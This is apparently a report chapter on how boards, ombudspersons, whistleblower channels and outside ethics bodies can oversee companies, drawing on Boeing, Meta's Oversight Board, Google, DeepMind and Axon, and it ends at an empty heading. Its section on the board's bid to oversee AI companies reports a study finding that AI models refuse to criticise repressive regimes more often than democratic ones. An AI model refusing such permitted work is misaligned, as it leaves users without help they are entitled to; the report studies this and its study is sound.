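Delaware law allows a company to recover losses from directors who failed to oversee it. Under the rule, which comes from the 1996 case *Caremark*, directors can be liable if they never tried to set up a system to bring serious problems to their attention, or if they had one and knowingly ignored what it revealed. Either way, they must have known that they were failing in their duty, so carelessness is not enough. Courts have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

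*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made such claims somewhat easier to bring. An ice cream company had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three customers died. Food safety was the company's most important legal risk, but its board had no committee for it, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received warnings but gave the board only favourable information. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled that the shareholders could sue, because these gaps suggested the directors had not tried to monitor food safety.

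Zurn found the allegations against Boeing "remarkably similar". Boeing argued that its board had followed the FAA's long review of the aircraft, but Zurn held that satisfying a regulator did not show that the directors were monitoring safety themselves. She also accepted that the first crash could count as a warning the directors had knowingly ignored. An email that one director, Arthur Collins, sent after the second crash suggested they knew what was missing. He recalled that every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device company where he and another Boeing director had served, began with product quality and safety.

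The ruling of 7 September 2021 let the claim against the directors go ahead but did not find them liable. *Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) places the ruling in a recent series of cases in which directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster.

Directors of an AI company incorporated in Delaware might face the same claim if one of its models caused a catastrophe. But food and aircraft safety were both heavily regulated, and AI developers face fewer rules that a court could point to. The duty requires directors to try to learn about the gravest dangers and not knowingly ignore them, but the law does not specify when they must stop a product. Because the claim belongs to the company, it covers the company's losses, not those of the people harmed.

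### A committee, a settlement and an ombudsperson

Boeing's board set up a temporary safety committee in April 2019 and a permanent one that August. The temporary committee held 18 fact-finding sessions, and more than half had only one director present.

The settlement followed in November 2021. According to Boeing's *Summary Notice of Pendency of Derivative Action* (2021), the directors' insurers were to pay Boeing $237.5 million, minus legal fees. ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement* reports that a judge approved the settlement and that the directors were fully insured, which makes it a weaker warning to other boards.

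Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to run an ombudsperson programme for at least five years. Carrier Management reported that the programme was for employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. More than 1,000 Boeing staff do this work, which includes approving designs and witnessing tests, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, an expert panel's review ordered by Congress. They act for the regulator while Boeing pays them, so a manager who is behind schedule has both a reason and the means to pressure them.

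The ombudsperson reports to Boeing's chief aerospace safety officer, according to *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a page by the shareholders' lawyers, Lieff Cabraser. When Boeing created the safety officer's post, its holder reported to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. The professional standards call for an ombudsperson to report to the highest authority possible, and this arrangement is well short of that. The staff who do the FAA's work also belong to the safety officer's organisation, so any complaint they make to the ombudsperson about how it is run goes to someone who works for its head.

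JD Supra's *Boeing Settles Shareholder Litigation* describes the ombudsman as an independent person who investigates concerns, while the expert panel describes a neutral person who advises and assists. Boeing set up the programme in 2022, so the company's obligation to keep it could end in 2027.

### Whether Boeing's employees trusted the channels

The panel published its findings in February 2024, after more than 250 interviews at six Boeing sites, seven surveys and a review of over 4,000 pages of documents. Its members came from NASA, the FAA, universities, airlines, other manufacturers and labour unions, including unions that represent Boeing staff.

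Boeing launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, in 2019. Employees told the panel that they doubted its anonymity. They did not understand which of several reporting systems to use, and most preferred to tell their manager. Telling a manager can work well, but the panel could not confirm that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. Employees who filed reports did not always learn the outcome.

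Employees feared retaliation because a manager who decided on their pay, promotion and discipline could also investigate safety reports from the same part of the company. Boeing had reorganised the staff who certify aircraft for the FAA to protect them from interference, and the panel thought this helped. But managers could still affect these employees' salaries and layoff rankings, and some of the staff said their bosses had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns.

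The panel relied mainly on interviews and gave no figure for how many employees distrusted Speak Up. Boeing's lawyers briefed some interviewees beforehand, which if anything would have made them more guarded. None of the panel's 27 findings concerns the ombudsperson programme, so its review does not show whether the programme worked.

The panel made 53 recommendations, including that Boeing make investigations more independent, explain Speak Up's anonymity better and tell people what happened to their reports. In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 and said it was tracking progress on each, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

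### What hotline data show

Evidence from other companies is more encouraging. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million employee reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The subjects included harassment, theft, accounting and workplace safety.

Stubben and Welch gave effect sizes from an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 3.9% fewer lawsuits pending the next year and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%.

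The two researchers think every company has problems and that a busy hotline shows employees are willing to mention them, not that the company has more trouble than others. *Throw Out Your Assumptions About Whistleblowing* (2020) adds that second-hand reports were on average more useful than first-hand ones, because people who report their own experience often raise minor grievances. It may therefore be worth listening to an AI engineer who has only heard that a colleague's alarming test result disappeared from a report.

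The study does not show that hotlines caused the drop in lawsuits. Companies with busy hotlines were also more profitable and tended to be better governed, and either could explain why fewer people sued them. Lawsuits and settlements are a poor guide to whether a hotline can prevent a rare disaster. The data came from NAVEX, a company that sells hotlines, although the researchers had reports from many firms.

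A hotline can also exist mainly for show. Soltes (2020) points out in *Paper Versus Practice* that lawmakers and regulators encourage companies to have one. A company therefore has a reason to set one up even if it doesn't want to hear complaints.

### Channels at AI companies

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to have an internal complaint channel. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

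California's new AI law requires developers to give certain employees a reasonable way to report anonymously that the company's work poses a catastrophic risk or breaks the law. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. Boeing's Safety Review Board had no such link to the directors, and employees complained that they did not hear back, so the law addresses two of the weaknesses in that case.

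California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company may not be covered. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law also does not protect contractors, whom AI companies often use to test models for dangerous behaviour.

Some developers had described internal channels before the law took effect. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets any employee report a possible breach under the company's policy on raising concerns. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously to the executive in charge of the policy, and a way to take complaints about that executive to the board. Boeing also had detailed procedures on paper. Outsiders can read such procedures,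 but it is much harder for them to see whether employees trust a channel.

### What an ombudsman could change without a power to halt

An ombudsman could make a real difference at an AI company whose directors can delay a launch and would if they knew of a danger. Larkfield, the invented company in the first section, plans to release a model on 1 June, and its directors have only two days to act on a dangerous test result from 20 May. If Larkfield had an ombudsman who reported to the directors, a tester could raise the result on 21 May and let the ombudsman pass it on that day. The directors would then have eleven days to question the chief executive and consult an expert.

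A channel that met only SB 53's minimum might be too slow. If Larkfield's directors received their quarterly report at the end of June, they would read about the tester's concern four weeks after the launch. If only four people ran the test, the chief executive could also probably guess who had made the anonymous complaint.

A warning can also change the directors' legal position, because they can no longer honestly say they did not know. If they knowingly ignore it, shareholders have part of the basis for an oversight claim. Such a claim is easier to support with a written record, which an informal and confidential office is not designed to produce. An AI company would therefore probably also need a formal investigator, to whom the ombudsman could refer an employee willing to go on the record.

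An ombudsman can do little if directors already know about a danger and accept it, as Lehman's did. Even if directors act, their decision may be reversed, as happened in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and he returned within days.

Ombudsmen's successes are hard to count, because an ombudsman who persuades a manager to fix a problem must keep the conversation confidential. The lack of well-known cases in which an ombudsman stopped a dangerous product is therefore only weak evidence that the role is ineffective.

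Employees can bypass an unwilling board if someone outside the company has the power to act. Since September 2022 the FAA has required manufacturers to investigate every claim that managers interfered with staff doing certification work for the FAA, and to send the agency the results. Those staff can also speak to FAA officials at any time, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. The FAA can ground an aircraft, but its employees told the expert panel that FAA managers had sometimes made agreements with Boeing that overruled the certification staff without consulting them. SB 53 likewise forbids AI developers to stop covered employees from going to outside authorities, but it does not give those authorities the power to halt a release.

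## Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has an outside Oversight Board that can give it orders, unlike an ombudsman, who can pass on a warning but not give an order. The board reviews Meta's decisions to remove individual posts or leave them up, and Meta has promised to carry out the rulings even when it disagrees with them. The promise does not cover the rules Meta applies to everyone's posts, or the design and launch of its products.

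Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the plan for the board in 2018, when the company, then called Facebook, was in serious trouble. A political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of millions of users, and critics held Facebook partly responsible for violence against the Rohingya, a persecuted minority in Myanmar. According to Meta's *Creating the Oversight Board*, the guiding idea was that the company should not decide so many important questions of speech and safety alone. In the podcast *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Kenji Yoshino, a law professor who sits on the board, said it began "out of utter crisis".

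### Who sits on the board and who pays for it

A 2019 charter sets out the board's powers, and bylaws cover its procedures. The board has 20 members from around the world, according to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Meta picked the first co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other founding members. The board now leads the search for new members.

Members can serve up to three three-year terms. Meta bars its employees, their spouses and its former employees from joining. Only the trustees who manage the board's money, not Meta, can remove a member, and the charter forbids them from doing so over a ruling. Schuett and colleagues recommend the same protection for the ethics board of an AI company.

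Meta funds the board through a trust. It announced contributions of $130 million in 2019 and $150 million in July 2022. The Oversight Board says that Meta cannot take this money back and that the trust can spend it only on the board's work. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three more years, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*.

Paying in advance protects the board only until the money runs out, because Meta decides whether to add more. A permanent fund would not have this weakness, but it would need about $750 million to produce $30 million a year at a 4% return.

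### From an appeal to a ruling

A user who thinks Meta was wrong to remove a post, or to leave someone else's up, must first go through the company's own appeals process. After Meta's final answer, the user has 15 days to appeal to the board, according to Lawfare. Meta can also refer cases to the board. The board chooses which cases to hear, but it cannot take one if the post is illegal in a country connected with the post.

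A panel of board members studies the case, invites public comments and asks Meta questions. It considers whether Meta followed its own rules, and then whether those rules are compatible with international human rights law. Yoshino compares this to a court that first applies a statute and then asks whether the statute is constitutional. The panel sends its draft to the whole board for approval before publication.

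One of the board's first cases concerned a Brazilian user's Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer. Meta's software had removed it because the photographs showed nipples, although the rules allowed nudity to raise awareness of the disease. When the board selected the case, Meta restored the post and argued there was nothing left to decide. The board ruled anyway and recommended better ways to detect such mistakes. In *Why Don’t All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?*, the board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, say Meta later developed new techniques for recognising such posts.

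### What Meta must obey and what it can refuse

The board can order Meta to remove a post, restore it or put a warning screen over it. Meta must comply unless doing so could break the law. It has also promised to apply each ruling to identical posts in the same context where technically feasible.

The board can recommend any other change, such as a new rule or better training for moderators. Meta must respond publicly to each recommendation but can reject it.

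A 2023 case about Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, involved both kinds of decision. In a speech on Facebook he had threatened his political opponents with violence, and Meta had left the video up. The board ordered Meta to remove it. Yoshino said the members waited anxiously, because Hun Sen could have blocked Facebook nationwide in response. Meta removed the video but refused the board's recommendation to suspend his accounts for six months.

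The board reviews posts after they appear. Neither its charter nor its bylaws gives it authority over how Meta designs its products, how it ranks posts, or when it launches new products. If Meta built a chatbot for teenagers, the board could criticise it, but Meta would not have to tell the board before the launch or wait for its opinion.

Douek (2024) points out in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that even the board's binding rulings have force only as long as Meta agrees that they do. No regulator will step in if Meta changes its mind. The board's own members say, however, that Meta has so far carried out every ruling, including the one on Hun Sen, which could have lost it a national market.

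### How much the board has changed

The board has issued more than 200 decisions in a little over five years. It has received millions of requests, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet*. Even if the total were only two million, the board would have ruled on about one in 10,000. By its own count, the board made 20 decisions in 2021, its first full year, and 14 of them overturned Meta's. The board looks for cases that are difficult or seem mistaken, so this 70% share does not show how often Meta's decisions are wrong overall.

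The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the board had corrected errors in dozens of cases, mostly by restoring speech, but that these were a tiny fraction of the errors people had brought to it. Kate Klonick, a law professor who observed the board's creation from inside the company, thinks critics make too much of the small caseload because many appeals concern plain mistakes that Meta is willing to reverse. The value of the board's recommendations has surprised her more. Yoshino, who asked repeatedly before joining whether the rulings would be binding, now also believes the recommendations have had more effect than the rulings.

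By its own count, Meta had responded to 326 of the Oversight Board's recommendations by the end of 2025 (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*). By the board's count, Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the board's recommendations "either whole or in part" (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026, *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*). The board's home page gives an older figure of 60% implemented or in progress (Oversight Board, 2024, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world*).

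When Meta adopts only part of a recommendation, it may leave out the most important part. Douek also objects that the board records whether Meta has made a change but not whether the change improves anyone's experience. For example, Meta now tells people which rule they broke when it removes a post. This is plainly better than silence, and it lets them rewrite the post or appeal, but it doesn't show whether Meta removes fewer posts by mistake. Turner reports that after the board's advice, Meta notified more of the users whose posts it had removed at a government's request, with increases of 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram over a year. These figures also don't show whether users benefited.

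Douek credits the board with real independence from Meta and with reforms that campaigners had sought for years without success. But she finds its use of human rights law shallow and thinks it has repeatedly avoided the hardest questions. Three episodes show how the board fared when Meta had more at stake than a single post.

### The Trump suspension

Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely on 7 January 2021, the day after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. Two weeks later it referred the case to the board, which had to consider whether the suspension should be permanent.

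On 5 May the board upheld Trump's suspension but not the open-ended penalty, because Facebook's rules did not provide for one. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty that its rules allowed. Facebook chose a two-year suspension, starting from the original date, and let Trump back in early 2023.

*Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong*, a December 2025 essay by the technology journalist Casey Newton, says the board "punted that decision back to Meta" and has largely faded from public view since. Douek has a similar complaint, as she thinks the board should make the final decision in high-profile cases. The board's approach has some merit, though. Facebook had imposed a penalty it had no rule for and then asked outsiders to settle the matter. If the board had picked a length for the penalty, Facebook could have avoided writing a rule for the next politician.

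The case also showed that Facebook could withhold information from the board. The board asked 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven, including some about whether its design and ranking of posts had made Trump's messages more visible. The board therefore ruled on Trump's account without knowing what part Facebook's own product had played.

### Cross-check

Meta's cross-check programme gave posts by politicians, celebrities and other prominent users extra review before removal. The board asked about the programme during the Trump case, and the company later told the board that it affected only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal, using documents leaked by an employee, reported that the programme had covered 5.8 million users in 2020. The board said publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and the company then asked the board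 for an opinion on the programme.

In its December 2022 opinion, the board found that when a prominent user broke the rules, the post stayed up for days during the additional review, when most people would see it. The board made 32 recommendations, such as hiding the most harmful posts until reviewers had finished and being more open about who was on the lists. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard quotes Klonick as saying at the time that the opinion showed the board's potential to bring "real reform and accountability".

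Meta accepted 11 of the recommendations in full and 15 in part. That is an adoption rate of 81% by the board's usual measure, which includes partial adoption, but only 34% counting full adoption alone. Meta refused to label the accounts of the politicians and business partners who received special treatment, so users still cannot tell who they are.

The board's advice on cross-check is probably its best result, since it changed a system that affected millions of accounts. But the board learned the size of the programme from a newspaper report on leaked documents. Without the leak, it would have had only Meta's misleading answer, and it had no power to search the company's records.

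### January 2025: the rules change without the board

On 7 January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, relax its rules on hate speech and stop proactively looking for many kinds of violation. Engadget reports that he led the push for the changes after meeting Trump, who was about to return to office. Meta had sometimes asked the board for advice on major policy changes, but it did not consult the board on these.

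These changes almost certainly affected more posts than all of the board's rulings combined, but they did not break any promise Meta had made. Meta had agreed to follow the board's decisions on particular posts and to respond to its recommendations, but not to consult it before changing the rules. Because the board judges posts partly by Meta's own rules, changing them also changes what the board can hold the company to. The board also applies human rights law, which Meta cannot rewrite, but when it finds that a rule falls short of that law, it can only recommend that Meta change the rule.

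A coalition of more than 250 campaigners, researchers and fact-checkers urged the board's members to resign together, saying Meta had "abandoned any pretense of oversight", according to Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta’s Oversight Board to resign in protest*. A mass resignation would have embarrassed Meta, but it would also have ended the rulings and the public answers. The board stayed, and in April 2025 it said Meta had announced the changes "hastily", with no public information on whether it had first examined their effect on human rights, TheWrap reported.

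Meta did not restore the old arrangements, but it later consulted the board on whether to extend Community Notes, in which users add context to each other's posts, beyond the United States. The board agreed in the second half of 2025 to give an opinion. The consultation was about how to expand a system that Meta had already chosen for the United States.

### Deepfakes and the limits of repeated advice

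Meta has accepted the board's advice on AI-made images and video, but the problem has continued. In early 2024 the board considered a misleadingly edited video of President Joe Biden. It agreed that Meta could leave the video up, because Meta's rule covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. But the board criticised the rule as far too narrow, and Meta agreed to label a wider range of AI-made and altered content. Yoshino cites this as one of the board's successes.

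In later decisions the board urged Meta to invest in better detection and to work with other platforms. The Oversight Board's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* called on Meta and the rest of the industry to act faster. Then, on 17 September 2026, the board found Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Bell (2026) reported in Engadget. It also asked the company to prioritise AI content that users report. Its announcements that day dealt with deepfakes containing hate speech and with AI images used to bully people who are not public figures.

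By the board's own account, Meta's rules were still inadequate after more than two years of its advice, some of which Meta adopted. The technology was improving quickly over that time, so the rules might have been even worse without the board. A body that could delay Meta's own image and video generators until the safeguards were ready would have had another way to press for better rules, although much of the harmful material comes from other companies' tools.

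### A board that may run out of money

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told members it might stop funding the board after 2028. Meta had already cut the board's funding in 2026 and signalled further cuts for 2027 and 2028, and staff expected another round of layoffs. According to Engadget, Meta had handed over only half of the funding for 2028, which was already lower than in earlier years.

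The next month Meta agreed to add to the trust. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the money would secure the board's work through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases to it. Tolomia (2026) notes in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* that the announcement did not disclose the amount. Press reports put it at $13 million, less than half of what Meta had earlier promised for a single year. The payment does not necessarily change Meta's plans for after 2028, according to *Meta gives Oversight Board $13 million to keep it afloat through 2028*.

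Meta cut the board's money while it was reducing costs to pay for AI infrastructure and moving moderation from people to software. There is no evidence that it did so to punish a particular ruling. But members who want the board to survive now have a reason to avoid angering Meta, even though it cannot fire them. They have continued to criticise Meta since the cuts, including in the deepfake findings. On 20 October 2026 the co-chairs also issued a statement on Meta's handling of an Instagram account called "No Kings" and on coming elections in Brazil and elsewhere (Oversight Board, 2026).

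### The bid to oversee AI companies

The board has been looking for work beyond Meta. In July 2026 it published a study of how AI models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and Meta respond to requests for political criticism. The models refused requests about repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests about more democratic ones, according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026). The board called this "censorship by proxy", because a government's restrictions on speech can limit what people in other countries write.

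The ratio alone is not enough to judge how serious the problem is. A rise in refusals from 2% to 5% would be a nuisance, but one from 30% to 70% would make the models nearly useless for criticising some governments. The study showed that the board can examine AI companies without their permission, much as a university or a campaign group can. The board had no power to make any of the five companies respond.

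Several members have also argued that AI companies need bodies like theirs. Suzanne Nossel analysed the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models, which sets out the principles they should follow. According to Yoshino and Lemos, she argues that the document has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, published in September, Nossel (2026) draws on her time on the board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require.

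Yoshino and Lemos give the most detailed design. They want a body that takes specific decisions and publishes its reasons. Its members would come from many parts of the world and serve staggered fixed terms. The company could remove them only for cause, and could not withdraw the body's funding or change its standards for convenience. Some decisions would bind the company and others would be advisory, but the company would have to respond publicly to both. Yoshino and Lemos also criticise the trust that helps govern Anthropic for its secrecy and its one-year terms.

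Meta's board already has most of these features, and Meta still changed its rules in January 2025 without consulting the board. The design leaves the body's remit to be settled separately for each company, and in Meta's case the remit was the problem. An AI company could adopt everything on the list but give the body authority only over complaints about a chatbot's individual answers. The body would then have no say over the release of a more dangerous model. To influence a launch, the body would need a remit that covers launches, and the company would have to consult it before the release.

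On 1 October 2026 the board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the board calls for any oversight body to have a diverse membership, be independent of the companies it oversees and not work in isolation. Meta had by then promised the White House that a committee of its own directors would oversee AI. That committee would not be independent of Meta, because Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholders' votes.

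The members know more than almost anyone about how such a body works from day to day, but they have an interest in the answer. Their main funding may run out after 2028, and AI companies could replace it. Engadget reports that some of those companies have privately said they were open to working with the board. Meta would first have to agree to change the board's governing documents, and it had not done so by April. Members have received confidential briefings on Meta's systems for years, and Meta now competes with the companies they would advise.

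Klonick has no seat on the board to protect, and she has come to view it more favourably. She told Yoshino that many outside groups that were sceptical at first now value the board, as do some of Meta's most senior people, who once tried to kill it. She said the policy staff like it because it does difficult thinking for them. Her account is useful because she followed the board closely, but it is second-hand, and managers might also like an overseer because it rarely gets in their way. Newton's newsletter introduced his essay with the words "few are satisfied with the result".

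Another old criticism is that the board helps Meta avoid regulation by lending it respectability. Yoshino said he had seen no evidence of this, and that the board had not slowed the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. His point about that law is fair, but nobody can observe what legislators would have done without the board.

No other platform has copied Meta, as the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* acknowledges. Yoshino approached people he knew at other companies, who repeatedly turned him down. They did not want to join a body that seemed to be controlled by Meta or to give a competitor the credit, and they could read the board's published opinions for free. If he were starting again, he would have all the companies pay into the board from the beginning, much as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for AI laboratories. Since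 that did not happen in social media, he expects each AI company would need its own board.

Staff at TikTok, YouTube and other platforms that had considered a board gave Klonick a simpler explanation. They said their companies did not have to create one because their reputations were not suffering as badly as Meta's. Yoshino fears that AI companies will reason the same way until they face a crisis on a similar scale.

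## Outside ethics boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon

Meta's Oversight Board can give orders about individual posts but has no say over product launches. Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, and Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up outside boards to consider the technology itself. Most of these boards could only give advice. Google dissolved its council before the first meeting. The reviewers of DeepMind's health unit could look into almost anything the unit did, and Axon's board discussed products the company had not yet decided to build.

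### Google: a council that ended before it met

Google published a set of AI Principles in June 2018, after protests over its work on Project Maven, a military drone programme. On 26 March 2019 it announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on hard questions under those principles, such as face recognition. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) named eight members, including the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns, the drone company executive Dyan Gibbens, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on its discussions.

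Google had not settled what the council would discuss. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, said he wanted to see "what agenda they want to set", according to NDTV's *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics* (2019). In his announcement, Walker did not promise the members access to unreleased products or commit Google to answering their advice. Google also had an internal review process, in which a team made initial assessments and a council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases (9to5Google, 2019).

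Many Google employees objected to James because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. By 1 April, almost a thousand people, including Google staff and academics, had signed a letter against the council's membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). South China Morning Post's *Google scraps artificial intelligence ethics board* reports that Gibbens's presence revived worries about military work, and that one member had already resigned. Bryson added to the trouble by saying she knew "worse about one of the other people", IT Pro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week* reports.

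Google ended the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that the company would find other ways to get outside opinions. The protesters blamed Google's choice of members. Google's explanation has some merit, since a politically diverse council will probably include people whom many employees dislike. But Google had chosen all eight members, and it dissolved the whole council instead of replacing one or two of them.

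The campaign did not stop any product. The same executives made the final decisions in April 2019 as before March, a point reflected in the title of The Star's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019).

### DeepMind's ethics board

DeepMind's founders had sought much stronger protection when Google bought their London company in 2014. The two sides signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale, according to a magazine report summarised by 9to5Google. The contract was meant to stop Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. It also gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind created. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

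This would be a remarkable power, but the account comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. The board's membership was secret, and all three founders were rumoured to be members. If so, the board was not independent of DeepMind's managers, even if it was independent of Google. The board would reportedly have gained control only once AGI existed, and people disagree about what counts as AGI. DeepMind could have released many less advanced but still dangerous systems before then.

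### The reviewers of DeepMind's health unit

Far more is public about the panel that reviewed DeepMind Health, a unit founded in February 2016. The unit's main product was Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of sudden kidney damage. To test the app, the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals in the National Health Service (NHS), had sent DeepMind identifiable records on 1.6 million patients in late 2015. The transfer drew heavy criticism after New Scientist reported it in April 2016.

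DeepMind gave the nine members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) unusual freedom. The panel had £50,000 a year, its own secretariat and the right to hire any expert without the company's approval. Its members signed no secrecy agreements and could speak freely to the press. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. In the first report, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wrote that companies change their practices when they open themselves to scrutiny. He wanted critics who would "yell at us", and admitted that the company's lawyers had needed some persuading to go without secrecy agreements.

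The reviewers used this freedom to hire a lawyer, who saw the full contracts and concluded that the Royal Free, not DeepMind, was legally responsible for how the patients' data were used. They also paid a security firm to test the app and the data centre. The firm found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity.

Britain's data protection regulator announced in July 2017, the day before the reviewers published their first report, that the Royal Free had broken data protection law. It agreed with the panel's lawyer about DeepMind's legal role, which makes it less likely that DeepMind's money had bought a favourable opinion. DeepMind nevertheless admitted that it had underestimated how complex the NHS and its rules on patient data were, and that it should have been more accountable to patients.

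The company responded to much of the report. It fixed some of the security weaknesses, planned to fix others, and published its contracts with two more hospital groups online. The head of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies that handle sensitive data to set up similar panels, according to the Science Media Centre. But the panel was set up too late to prevent the original transfer of records, and it had no authority over the hospitals that supplied them.

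In its second report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to break promises that went beyond what the law required. It also asked how much a new chief executive could change. The panel recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its promises last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners.

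The same report set out new terms for the panel. The members had been unpaid, and they thought this could not continue as the work grew. They proposed a fee of £6,157 a year each, or about £55,000 for all nine, which was more than the panel's entire original budget. DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members. The panel also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report. Each change was defensible, but together they made the panel somewhat more dependent on the company it reviewed.

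DeepMind welcomed "robust challenges" from the reviewers in its reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). Five months later, on 13 November 2018, the company announced that the Streams team would move to Google. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) presented the move, which also meant the end of the panel, as a way to help far more patients.

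According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, DeepMind explained that the panel had been a governance structure for a British unit, which was now joining a global operation. That was a reason to change the panel's membership or set up a broader one. But Medical Device Network reported that Google announced no plans to replace the panel or to keep publishing NHS contracts as DeepMind had done.

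The reviewers' concern about promises proved justified within months. They could not stop DeepMind from ending the panel, because they had access to the unit's work only through DeepMind's goodwill. The sponsor of a drug trial can also disband its monitoring board, but the FDA expects the sponsor to explain why. DeepMind did not have to satisfy any comparable authority before it ended the panel.

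### DeepMind's bid for legal autonomy

DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a separate legal structure from Google. Google called off the talks in April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The options had included a partial spin-off and a legal form used by non-profit groups (Singh, 2021, *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*).

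The founders reportedly argued that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google answered that independence made no sense after it had put so much money into DeepMind. Both arguments are reasonable, but Google could settle the matter because it owned the laboratory. If the 2014 contract had given DeepMind the protection that an unnamed source described, the founders would have had less need to ask for more.

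After the talks ended, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Such a board may know the technology well and be able to stop a project, but it is part of management, so it can't restrain Google's senior managers when they all want the same launch.

DeepMind has since moved closer to Google. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Nolan (2026) writes in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the executive who took over daily operations reports directly to Google's chief executive. Engineers told Nolan that DeepMind was losing some of its independence. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

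### Axon: early access and a decision against face recognition

Axon, a major police supplier, set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018. According to most accounts, the board had 12 members, including specialists in technology, policing and privacy. Its chair was Barry Friedman, a law professor who founded the Policing Project at New York University. The members knew that Axon could reject their advice, and it sometimes did. In return, they learned what products the company was considering early enough to argue against them.

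In 2019 Axon's ethics board concluded that face recognition was too inaccurate and biased for body cameras. A false match to a wanted person could lead an officer to stop or even attack an innocent passer-by. Axon accepted the advice and said police use of the technology raised serious ethical concerns.

The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) lists other results. Axon withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media, supported legislation to control licence plate readers, and created a group through which community representatives could comment on its products. This is the members' own list, and Axon might have done some of these things anyway. But in its decision on face recognition, Axon gave up a feature that police forces might have bought, without an order from a court or regulator.

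### The Taser drone

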